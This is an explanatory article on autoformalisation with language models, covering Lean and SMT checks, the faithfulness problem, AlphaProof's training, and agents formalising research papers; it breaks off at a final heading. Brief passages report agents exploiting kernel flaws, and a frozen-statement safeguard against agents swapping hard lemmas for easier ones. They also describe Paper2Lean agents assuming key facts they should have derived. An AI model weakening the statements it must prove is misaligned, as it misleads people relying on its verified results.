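# Autoformalisation with language models beyond mathematics

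## What autoformalisation is and what a computer check can establish

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary text into a formal language, now usually done by a large language model. A formal language has a fixed grammar and gives every expression an exact meaning, so a program can draw conclusions from a formal text, or check someone else's, without guessing what the writer meant. Symbolic logic is one such language, and computer scientists have built many others for expressing theorems, access rules and planning problems.

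The term "autoformalisation" comes from mathematics, where language models now translate well enough to formalise whole research papers. People in other fields have taken up the idea, hoping that a computer could check a scientific argument, a safety requirement or a tax rule as strictly as it checks a theorem. How reasonable that hope is depends on what a computer check establishes.

### Proof assistants and solvers

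A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, whether by a person or a language model. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Lean is also a programming language, and much of its appeal comes from Mathlib, a shared library of formal definitions and theorems. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, puts Mathlib at over two million lines, covering most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of what graduate students learn. Someone who wants to state a theorem about prime numbers takes the definition of a prime from Mathlib, where experts have already checked it.

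An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver needs no proof from its user. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, define satisfiability modulo theories as the problem of determining whether a first-order formula can be true under some background theory, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers. (A first-order formula makes statements about individual things and joins them with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is".) The user gives the solver formulas and asks whether they can all be true together. If they can, the solver returns an example. In course notes from the University of Maryland, the solver looks for values that make both "a or not b" and "not a or c" true, and returns a, b and c all false. With the added requirement that a be false and b true, it returns "unsat", which means that no such values exist.

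The same facility can be used to test whether a conclusion follows from assumptions. The user asks for a case in which the assumptions hold and the conclusion fails, and if the solver shows that there is none, the conclusion follows. This cannot work for every question, because no program can decide all problems of deduction, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936. According to the tutorial for the solver cvc5, SMT therefore relies on theories in which a program can always reach an answer, and on heuristics for the rest.

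### Stating a theorem and proving it

Formalising a statement and proving it are separate tasks, though people use "theorem" for a statement with or without a proof. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, starts with the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for non-negative numbers a and b. The Lean version introduces the two numbers, assumes that neither is negative and then, after a colon, states the inequality. The proof goes after a further symbol, where the guide at first puts only the placeholder "sorry". Lean accepts this formal statement without a proof, but issues a warning.

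A conjecture can have a formal statement long before it has a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before anyone proved it. False claims can be stated formally too. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for newcomers, points out that anyone can define and name the statement 2 + 2 = 5. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a less obvious example, a version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This compiles without an error, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no proof of it will compile.

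### A general definition

Mathematicians had little need to define autoformalisation because everyone in the field knew what formalising a theorem involved, but the word had no agreed meaning outside mathematics. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala et al., 2025) traced the term back to 2018 and surveyed 81 papers that translate natural language into formal languages for reasoning. The term appeared in all 32 papers on mathematics with proof assistants, 8 of the 30 on logic and declarative programming, and none of the 16 on planning. Yet the planning papers do much the same kind of translation. For example, one turns an English description of flying an aeroplane between two airports into a formal action, with the conditions it requires and the changes it causes.

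Mensfelt and colleagues propose a definition that covers all of this work. It has four elements: an informal language, the part of it that concerns one domain (descriptions of two-player games, for instance), a formal language that supports reasoning, and a criterion of equivalence, E. Formalising means turning an expression from that part of the informal language into a well-formed expression of the formal language that is equivalent to it under E. In autoformalisation, a computing system does this automatically. The definition deliberately leaves E open because a formal language can rarely express everything that an English sentence conveys, so the people who use a translation have to decide which aspects of the meaning it must preserve.

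No program can directly apply a criterion about intended meaning, so the definition includes a computable stand-in, the validation criterion V. How good the stand-in is varies a lot. In one of the survey's examples, a language model translates a puzzle that asks whether all squares are shapes, given that all squares have four sides and all four-sided things are shapes. V checks whether the answer a prover derives from the translation matches the known answer. But a translation that dropped both premises and assumed that all squares are shapes would also pass. V does better on a game in which a couple choose between the opera and a football match. The game has only four combinations of choices, and the validating program compares the payoffs for each with the correct ones. This checks everything of practical importance, but only because there are few cases and someone already knows the right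 answer to each.

The term has kept spreading. *Law And Order* (2026) applies it to tax law, and *Closing the Loop* (2026) to statutes, regulations and precedent. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, apply it to security rules at Amazon Web Services.

### Form, proof and meaning

A reader of a formal text can ask whether it is well formed, whether the claimed conclusion follows from it, and whether it means the same as the source. A translation that keeps the source's meaning is called faithful.

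Software can determine whether a formal statement is well formed. A parser checks the grammar, and in Lean a type checker also rejects nonsense such as comparing a visitor with a number.

Software also settles whether a conclusion follows, provided that the checker is sound. In Lean, a component called the kernel ultimately accepts or rejects each proof, and AI agents have become very effective at finding flaws in it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two post-mortems on such flaws from August 2026 alone. Lean's developers responded by shipping four additional kernels. One comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency, which assumes that set theory is consistent. If a user runs all the kernels, a false proof would have to pass every one.

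According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement". Even the strictest procedure in that manual begins with a file of statements that the user must trust or check by hand. A tool called comparator then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly those statements. Volunteers followed this approach when they certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Dozens of people compiled the code, several kernels accepted the proof, and two programs matched the proved theorem against the statement in Mathlib. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites careful vetting by experts in Lean and number theory as evidence that Mathlib's statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

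Mensfelt and colleagues write that a fully automatic check of meaning "appears impossible even in principle", because what people mean by ordinary language is itself informal. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, reach a similar view by comparing the problem with testing code. A programmer can run a program on test inputs and check the results, but nobody can run an English sentence alongside its formal version. Neither argument rules out partial checks. The opera-or-football game shows that a partial check can be very good, although the right answers in that check came from outside the software.

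### A museum's entry rule

Suppose a museum displays this notice: "Visitors under 12 enter free unless they come with a school group." Suppose also that the museum has no other rule about free entry, so that everyone whom the notice does not exempt pays. A translator needs three terms. For a visitor v, Age(v) is the visitor's age in whole years, School(v) is true if v comes with a school group, and Free(v) is true if v enters free. Here are three candidate translations, each of which applies to every visitor v:

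- **A:** Free(v) ↔ (Age(v) < 12 ∧ ¬School(v))
- **B:** Free(v) ↔ (Age(v) ≤ 12 ∧ ¬School(v))
- **C:** (Age(v) < 12 ∧ ¬School(v)) → Free(v)

The sign ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and ↔ means "exactly when". Under A, a visitor enters free exactly when she is under 12 and does not come with a school group, which is the museum's rule. B differs from A in one sign. C has the same condition as A but runs in one direction only. All three are well formed, and all three yield the correct conclusion that an eight-year-old who comes with her parents enters free. The differences appear only when we try other visitors.

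| Visitor | Museum's rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 8, with her parents | free | free | free | free |
| Aged 8, with a school group | pays | pays | pays | undecided |
| Aged 12, with her parents | pays | pays | free | undecided |
| Aged 40, alone | pays | pays | pays | undecided |

The twelve-year-old exposes B. She is not under 12, so she should pay, and B lets her in free. A proof assistant gives no protection against this mistake, as a few lines of Lean show:

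```lean
def EntersFree (age : Nat) (school : Bool) : Prop :=
  age ≤ 12 ∧ school = false

theorem twelve_enters_free : EntersFree 12 false := by
  simp [EntersFree]
```

The first two lines define free entry as in B. The last two state and prove that a twelve-year-old without a school group enters free. The proof is valid, but the museum would still charge her. *Law And Order* warns of the same problem in tax law, where a well-formed program can encode a different rule from the one in the legal text.

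The case of the forty-year-old shows that C is too weak. Given C and the facts that a visitor is 40 and alone, an SMT solver finds no contradiction in adding either that he enters free or that he pays, so C doesn't determine whether he pays. Nor does it determine this for the child in the school group, although the notice explicitly mentions school groups. A ticket machine that let everyone in free would satisfy C. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) treats this as the characteristic danger in software, where a program can pass verification against a specification too weak to capture what its users wanted.

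Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, call a formula sound if it admits only behaviours the user intends, and complete if it admits all of them. A correct formula is both. C is complete but unsound, because it admits every correct outcome at the ticket desk and many incorrect ones. B is neither sound nor complete, because it admits free entry for the twelve-year-old and excludes the outcome in which she pays.

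The harm an incorrect formula does depends on its use. A parent who relies on C to conclude that her eight-year-old enters free will always be right. Acar and Goldweber call a formula like C necessary, meaning that the intended rule implies it. Necessary formulas are safe to rely on. But a ticket machine has to enforce the rule, so its formula must be sufficient, meaning that it implies the intended rule, and C does not.

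A solver can help compare A and B by finding a visitor they treat differently. It will return a 12-year-old without a school group, the only kind of visitor for whom the two formulas give different results. But it cannot determine which result is correct. Dai and colleagues explain in their definitions that the set of intended behaviours "is known only to the user", so no program can compare a formula with it.

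Even the judgement on C depends on information outside the notice. If the museum also admitted pensioners free under a separate rule, A would contradict that rule, and C would be the better translation of this one sentence. Acar and Goldweber discuss a case with more at stake, the policy that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated". A language model may translate this as requiring certificates from both client and server, or as requiring any valid credential, such as an API key. If the service handles credit cards, an industry standard that the policy does not mention also requires proof of authorisation specific to payments.

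### Things outside the formal text

Formula A has a gap too, because School(v) is only a symbol and nothing in A determines which children come with a school group. Reasoning from A cannot settle whether a girl who misses the bus and joins her class inside the museum counts. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) defines its task so that a translation may include labels giving each symbol's intended meaning in ordinary language. Readers have to infer that meaning from context if a system omits the labels, and they still have to interpret ordinary language if it supplies them.

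This difficulty is largely absent from mathematics. The definition of a prime number completely determines which numbers are prime, so there are no primes in the outside world that it could fail to match. But a physics paper may be about a real plasma, an engineering requirement about a brake that will be built, and a tax statute about what people earn. A formal model of any of these could follow its source's wording exactly, support valid proofs, and still give wrong answers about the plasma, the brake or the tax bill. Two questions therefore remain open in science, engineering and law: whether language models can produce formal models whose conclusions hold for the things the texts describe, and how to detect when those conclusions don't hold.

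## How AlphaProof and its relatives turned informal problems into training material

In 2022, language models had little formal mathematics to learn from. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* that one of the largest formal libraries took up only 180 megabytes, less than 0.18% of the training data of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code. Almost no texts paired informal statements with their formal versions. Even so, with only a few example translations in its prompt, Codex perfectly translated 38 of 150 school competition problems (25.3%) into the language of the proof assistant Isabelle.

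In a separate trial, Codex translated a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students. The problem is to prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex's version correctly assumes that such a function exists and sets a contradiction as the goal. Codex's most common failure was to miss the formal term for an informal phrase. For example, it often failed to connect "the greatest possible value" with Isabelle's function for a maximum.

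Wu and colleagues then used such translations for training. Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the results were well formed. A second model, which wrote Isabelle proofs, proved 782 of these statements, and the researchers trained it further on those proofs. After another round, its success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems formalised by hand, had risen from 29.9% to 35.2%. The training helped even though, if the sample of 150 is a guide, most of the 3,363 statements were mistranslations. The share may have been lower among those the model proved.

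### Eighty million formal statements

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, uses the same idea on a far larger scale. It learns by reinforcement learning, making many attempts while training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof's Olympiad result in July 2024, and the full method appeared in *Nature* in November 2025.

DeepMind's earlier AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and every game of chess starts from the same position. Mathematics has no such starting position, so a system learning to prove things needs a great variety of statements to attempt, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Because people had formalised only a tiny fraction of the problems available in ordinary language, they built a translator to formalise more of them.

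The AlphaProof team fine-tuned (further trained) Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's general language model at the time, to translate informal problems into Lean. Experts formalised about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini imitated that reasoning for other problems, which brought the training set to about 7,000 examples. The fine-tuned model then repeatedly tried to translate problems that experts had already formalised. A version of AlphaProof running on limited compute tried to prove each attempt equivalent to the expert's statement. The attempts that passed were added to the training set, which eventually held about 70,000 examples.

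Over the whole project, the translator turned about one million informal problems into about 80 million formal statements. There are so many because the team kept several translations of each problem, to raise the chance that at least one was right, and translated the same problems again as the translator improved. Where a problem asked for an answer ("Find all n…"), the team supplied plausible answers so that there was something to prove. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's chip for AI), compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning.

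Many of the translations were wrong. Shortly before the 2024 Olympiad, a panel of about three Lean experts judged translations of 50 past Olympiad problems and 50 from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. These translations had already passed a majority vote and several automatic filters. The panel judged 60% of the Olympiad problems and 64% of the Putnam problems to be correctly translated. Among the Olympiad problems, the rate was 81% in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics.

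### Proof search and the reward from Lean

People usually build a Lean proof from tactics, which are short commands that change what remains to be proved. For example, one tactic splits the goal "P and Q" into two goals. AlphaProof's neural network takes the current state of a proof and outputs a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many steps remain. Before it attempted any translated problem, the network trained on a large body of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib.

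A search program uses these outputs to build a tree of partial proofs. It samples a few tactics, runs each one in Lean and discards those that cause errors. It then continues from the states that the remaining tactics produce, concentrating on the branches the network rates most promising. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts that must all be proved, the search prioritises the part that looks hardest.

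Each tactic receives a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof branches, only the longest branch counts toward the score. Lean checks every finished proof, and the network learns only from successful attempts.

A program called the matchmaker selects which statement AlphaProof attempts next. In half of the attempts, AlphaProof tries to prove the statement, and in the other half it tries to disprove it by proving its negation. The matchmaker gives the most weight to statements that AlphaProof solves on some attempts but not on others. In the settings that Hubert and colleagues list, these statements have a weight of 1, those that repeatedly go unsolved have a weight of 0.1, and those that AlphaProof proves every time have a weight of 0.001. Disproved statements have a weight of 0, so they are not attempted again.

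When even a long search fails to solve a problem, AlphaProof trains again on material derived from that problem. Gemini writes variants of the Lean statement, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results. Promising variants serve as seeds for more, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the prover then goes through the usual training loop, trying to prove or disprove the variants and the original problem. The question of faithfulness doesn't arise for the variants, because they are not translations of informal text.

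AlphaProof solved 43.7% of 258 expert-formalised past Olympiad problems outside geometry with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem. The extra training raised this to 58.3%, but took 500 TPU-days per problem.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Experts formalised the five Olympiad problems outside geometry by hand, rather than with the automatic translator, as soon as the organisers released them. Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who judged the solutions, had indicated that they mainly cared whether the system could solve the formally stated problems. Formalising the problems was not routine even for experts, and their first attempts at Problem 5, in combinatorics, failed on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalised Problems 1, 2 and 6.

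Several of the problems required an answer as well as a proof. Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of these problems, and AlphaProof had ten minutes to try to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

AlphaProof proved Problems 1, 2 and 6, each after two to three days of extra training on variants. Only five human contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaProof solved neither of the combinatorics problems, while a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. The result is strong evidence of AlphaProof's ability to prove formal statements, but it is little evidence about translation, because people had translated the problems.

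### Why a mistranslated problem is still a usable exercise

Hubert and colleagues write that each translated statement is a useful training instance "regardless of its fidelity to the original natural-language problem". Suppose a translator miscopies the 1987 problem and writes n + 1986 instead of n + 1987. The statement that no such function exists is now false, because applying f(n) = n + 993 twice adds 1986. AlphaProof can find this function, and Lean will accept the disproof. The network gets valid practice with functions of this kind, even though no Olympiad ever set the problem.

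This tolerance has limits. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so a prover trained on many such statements would mostly practise finding contradictions. *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Weng, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers of another system, DeepSeek-Prover, dealt with this. They had the model grade the formal statements, then removed those with low grades and any whose assumptions allowed the model to prove something false. The translations presumably also have to resemble real mathematics on the whole, or practice on them would not carry over to real problems. DeepMind did put a lot of work into making its translator more accurate.

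A formal model of a law or a machine, however, has to be accurate. DeepMind could discard AlphaProof's statements after using them to train a better prover, but people who formalise a tax rule or the requirements for a brake want the formal text itself and will rely on what it implies. Formula B for the museum's entry rule, which wrongly lets twelve-year-olds in free, would work as a training exercise, but a ticket machine that used it would lose the museum money.

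Disproof is also less helpful for stipulated rules, such as age limits and tax thresholds. A mistranslated theorem is often false, and a good prover can disprove it. But a wrong age limit or tax threshold can be just as consistent as the right one, which leaves the prover with nothing to refute.

Errors also matter more when every part of a text has to be right. If a translator had a 60% chance of getting each provision of a statute right, independently of the others, it would translate a ten-provision statute without error about 0.6% of the time. Even at 95% per provision, it would succeed only about 60% of the time.

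### Models trained to translate

Unlike a prover, the translator cannot learn from wrong translations, so it needs pairs of informal and formal statements that match. The easiest way to produce these turned out to be translating formal statements into informal ones. Wu and colleagues had found that Codex was much better at translating Isabelle into English than the reverse, with 29 of 38 statements more or less correct. Weng and colleagues report that other researchers therefore used GPT-4 to translate two of the largest formal libraries, one in Isabelle and one in Lean, into English. *Multilingual Mathematical Autoformalization* (2023) found that a model trained on pairs in both formal languages produced translations that were acceptable after minor corrections 16% of the time in Isabelle and 18% in Lean, compared with 6–11% for models trained on only one.

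More specialised translators followed, including Herald, Kimina-Autoformalizer and Goedel-Formalizer. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates their weaknesses with a puzzle about a customer who needs at least 550 doughnuts. The shop sells them by the dozen at $7.49 a dozen, so she has to buy 46 dozen for $344.54. Kimina-Autoformalizer misread the English and applied the price to each doughnut, which would bring the bill to $4,134.48. Claude 4, a general model from Anthropic, did not know Lean well enough and used a function that does not exist.

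StepFun-Formalizer's training was meant to address both problems. To teach it Lean, the researchers had Kimina-Autoformalizer write 16 translations of each of about 256,000 problems. Software discarded the ill-formed ones, grouped the rest by whether Lean could prove them equivalent, and picked one from the largest group. Another language model then removed trivial and self-contradictory statements, which left about 183,000 pairs of problems and translations. To teach it to interpret the English, the researchers added 5,800 examples with step-by-step reasoning from the problem to a statement that people had written or reviewed. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if Lean could prove the model's statement equivalent to the reference statement and 0 if not. Lean alone could check the AlphaProof prover's work, but this reward also requires a correct translation for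 comparison.

StepFun-Formalizer's first attempt matched the reference statement for 40.5% of the problems in one benchmark and 26.7% in another. Large general models from the first half of 2025 scored 18–23% and 20–25% on the same two benchmarks. On a third benchmark, of combinatorics problems, the general models did slightly better, scoring 8–10% against StepFun-Formalizer's 6.9%. The automatic comparison was strict and probably missed some correct translations, but human experts who reviewed a small sample of StepFun-Formalizer's output accepted only half of it.

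### From trained provers to general agents

Specialised systems have since lost much of their advantage. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a DeepMind system built around the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the basic version, Gemini edits a Lean file, reads the compiler's error messages and tries again, leaving notes for the next attempt if it runs out of turns. A fuller version also ranks and recombines partial proofs, and can call AlphaProof as a tool. In one run, AlphaProof proved all but one of the steps Gemini had proposed. Gemini broke the remaining step into smaller ones, and AlphaProof then completed the proof.

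The fuller version solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, for a few hundred dollars each. The basic version later solved the same 9, at a higher cost on the harder ones. The researchers see "an ongoing shift from specialized trained systems toward simple agentic loops". They compared the two versions only on problems the fuller one had already solved, so the results show that a general model with access to Lean can solve those problems too, but not which version would solve more of the 353.

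These proofs were supposed to settle open questions, so the formal statements again had to be faithful. Experts compared each solved problem's Lean statement with the original conjecture. In two of the Erdős problems, the agent's proofs revealed that "density" was ambiguous, and the agent had to solve both again after the team corrected the statements. Gemini also translated 492 open questions from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. For these, the agent first had to prove that the formal definition of each sequence gave the right first few terms. This check can expose a wrong definition but not a mistranslated conjecture, so the team reviewed the results by hand and counted 44 conjectures as correctly formalised and newly proved.

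According to Aarhus University, where one of the researchers behind AlphaProof Nexus works, the strongest systems now typically combine a general model with software that lets it act as an agent. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in August 2026 OpenAI released results on ten open problems by its then unreleased model Astra, with Lean proofs for all ten. Agents also formalise results from whole research papers. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), they formalised seven theorems from two papers.

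DeepMind's latest system in this line, AlphaProof Code, works on software. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that its agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal, down to the level of machine instructions. A mistake in the formal statement of those protections would matter to Signal's users, whereas a mistranslated Olympiad problem did not harm AlphaProof's training.

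## How AI agents formalise whole research papers

Mathematicians can now formalise a research paper without a laboratory's own system. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, uses the coding agents that OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the public. In April 2026 he and Julia Kempe finished formalising a well-known theory of partial differential equations. At the time, he did not expect to be formalising his own articles by the end of the year. By early October he had formalised four of them, along with several results by other people, in two to three weeks. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) explains how.

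### Armstrong's workflow

One of these projects was to formalise the Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem, which limits where solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid flow, can break down. Armstrong collects several papers with different proofs of the theorem in one folder. He then tells an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 to act as the orchestrator, which plans the project and assigns work to other agents. Its first task is to find the proof that is easiest to formalise. An agent running GPT-6 Astra does the research, an Opus agent audits the findings, and an agent running Sonnet, a cheaper Claude model, writes a detailed outline called the blueprint. Armstrong skips this stage if he already has a paper with a decent proof.

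The orchestrator next oversees the building of a dependency graph of the whole proof. Each statement is a node, and an arrow from one statement to another means that the second relies on the first. Agents write the main theorems and the key propositions and lemmas in Lean, then freeze them so that no agent can change them. Freezing lets the agents work in parallel, because one can rely on a lemma that another is still proving. It also stops an agent that gets stuck on a lemma from replacing it with an easier one.

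Most of the Lean code comes from up to eight agents running GPT-6 Luna, which is very cheap and gets about 80% of the work right. Up to four Sonnet agents audit the code and help clean up the rest. For difficult parts, the orchestrator can switch two of the Luna agents to a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Armstrong runs all this on a server with many processors, since a dozen agents may be compiling Lean at once. He gives these times and sizes:

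| Project | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two further regularity theorems for Navier–Stokes | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| His own 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
| A new paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol | 1–2 days | 87,000 |

Formalising one of his forthcoming papers took more than a million lines. In the first project the agents wrote about 8,600 lines an hour, far more than anyone could read. A person can still read the definitions and the main statements, and learning to do so need not take long. Taylor, who says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, found that about ten hours of classes prepared him to check the formal versions of his own papers.

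The approach also works outside Lean. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes having Claude formalise the main result of a financial mathematics paper in Isabelle. He calls himself "quite clueless" about the field, and he did little more than tell Claude to formalise the paper, repeatedly encourage it to keep going and occasionally suggest looking in Isabelle's archive of proofs. The formalisation took three weeks and over 100,000 lines.

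### Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem was a much larger job. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems and writing 13 million lines of Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has £1 million in funding over five years to formalise a more modern proof, compiled the code and used comparator to confirm that it proves the right statement. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he writes that the code takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib on a machine with 96 processor cores. In *AIProver* (2026), Jana, Hoang and colleagues note that mathematicians supplied the target statements and stayed involved, and they put the model's output at six billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

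The Fermat formalisation followed a proof that mathematicians had accepted since the 1990s, but the Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November 2026. According to the Lean community blog, volunteers ran the proof checkers on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the source files could not have interfered. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 175,187 modules, all of which compiled. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80.

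### Why missing groundwork decides success

Successful projects like these don't show how often agents fail. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, mostly MIT course notes. They deliberately chose results for which Mathlib lacks some of the groundwork. Experts with at least a PhD wrote each formal statement and the definitions it needs, and a second expert reviewed them. The models had to supply the proofs, with a budget of $200 per theorem. GPT-6 Astra proved 281 theorems, Claude Opus 5 came second with 211, and the weakest model proved 150. These scores measure how well models prove statements that experts have already formalised.

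Mostly the same theorems were hard for all the models. All nine proved the same 129 theorems, and none proved any of another 59. Astra missed only one theorem that some other model proved. If each model were strong in different fields, the results would have overlapped much less.

Theorems that need a lot of supporting material tend to be harder to formalise. A published proof can invoke a standard theory in half a sentence, but if Mathlib lacks that theory, the agent has to define its objects and prove their basic properties first. In Astra's successful proofs, 94% of the code that the result depended on was in supporting definitions and lemmas, and the typical proof used 24 of them. The longer Astra's solution to a problem, the fewer models solved it (correlation −0.84).

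Success varied by source. Astra proved all 25 theorems from a course on high-dimensional statistics but only 11 of 27 from one on elliptic curves. Arnal and colleagues attribute the difficulty more to missing groundwork than to the field, because no model was especially strong across a whole field. But the two explanations overlap, since Mathlib covers some fields less thoroughly than others.

### How often the formal text matches the paper

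When agents also write the statements, someone has to check what those statements mean. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) formalised 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, the study of finding the best value of a function. They first built a supporting library in Lean, partly by having another AI system formalise part of a standard textbook. Their agents then extracted every definition, lemma and theorem from each paper and arranged them in a dependency graph. For each item, one agent wrote a formal statement, a second compared it with the source, and a third corrected any discrepancy. Once the statements were frozen, other agents wrote the proofs.

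All 20 projects compiled with no proof missing. Four experts, two per paper, then compared the formal statements with the papers and judged 473 of the 494 items (95.7%) faithful. The 21 errors were all in seven papers, so 13 papers had none. If errors had occurred independently and at the same rate across all items, only about seven papers would have had none. Some papers are evidently harder to translate than others. Despite the high average, a quarter of the items in one paper were wrong.

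One of the errors concerned a remark that a certain trajectory converges in a strong sense if a function has the "Kadec–Klee property". The formal version never mentions the trajectory, which was the point of the remark, and only assumes the property and concludes that the property holds. Lean accepts a one-word proof of this, and the agent that compared the formal statement with the source had also approved it. The paper introduces the remark with "By a similar argument", so a reader has to work out the intended conclusion from earlier theorems.

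Errors can also enter after the semantic check. If an agent repeatedly fails to prove a statement, Paper2Lean lets it add assumptions that the planning agent identifies as missing. Sometimes this restores an assumption the paper made elsewhere, but in one case the agents assumed key facts they should have derived.

Jana and colleagues found much lower rates of correct translation. They tested AIProver and 39 other systems on 771 theorems with no public Lean version. Of these, 700 came from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant, and were put into English by a language model for the test. The other 71 came from a logic textbook. A Lean statement of a Mizar theorem counted as correct only if two language models each judged that it matched the Mizar original and that its English translation matched the English source. Each system had four attempts at each theorem, and the table gives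 the share of theorems it translated correctly at least once.

| System | Compiles | Complete proof of the right theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

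Codex and Claude Code are general coding agents, while AIProver and Numina-Lean-Agent specialise in Lean. AIProver's training rewards it mainly for stating the right theorem. An unfinished proof of the right theorem earns 0.50 points, while a complete proof of the wrong one earns 0.30. Adding AIProver to Claude Code nearly doubled the share of correct results, at an average cost of $1.55 per attempt.

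These percentages are less certain than those for Paper2Lean because language models did the judging. The two studies' results probably differ because Bai and colleagues worked in a single field, with a library prepared for it and a repair step for every statement, while the AIProver test used theorems selected for their long proofs.

### The dispute over unreadable proofs

Not everyone welcomes machine-written libraries on this scale. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, argue that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. Mathematicians learn from formalising because it makes them improve their definitions and notice generalisations, and they want the results in a form they can build on. In February 2026, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalise results on packing spheres in higher dimensions that a team of mathematicians was already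 working on. The team found the AI's code harder to clean up than to replace, so they wrote their own, still with a lot of help from AI.

Avigad and colleagues expect the Fermat code to have little lasting value either. They consider a lousy formalisation of existing results worse than none, and they fear that a rush to formalise everything will waste millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses and discourage people from doing the job well.

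Others value formalisation mainly as evidence of correctness. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his own proofs. Volunteers took from December 2020 to July 2022 to finish it. Taylor uses formalisation to check long papers in stages, when five or six largely separate parts have to fit together at the end. Once a part passes Lean's check, he can take more risks with the next. Buzzard hopes that agents will expose papers that rely on unpublished results "known to the experts".

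The value of an unreadable proof therefore depends on whether anyone doubted the theorem. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was right, and he says the formalisation tells mathematicians "essentially nothing" new about it. By contrast, it was the Lean code that convinced people of the Riemann proof within a day. Avigad and colleagues accept that Lean played a similar part in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. However, *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A formal tax code would have to be readable as well as correct, because officials would need to explain its results and amend it whenever the law changed.

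### What another domain would have to supply

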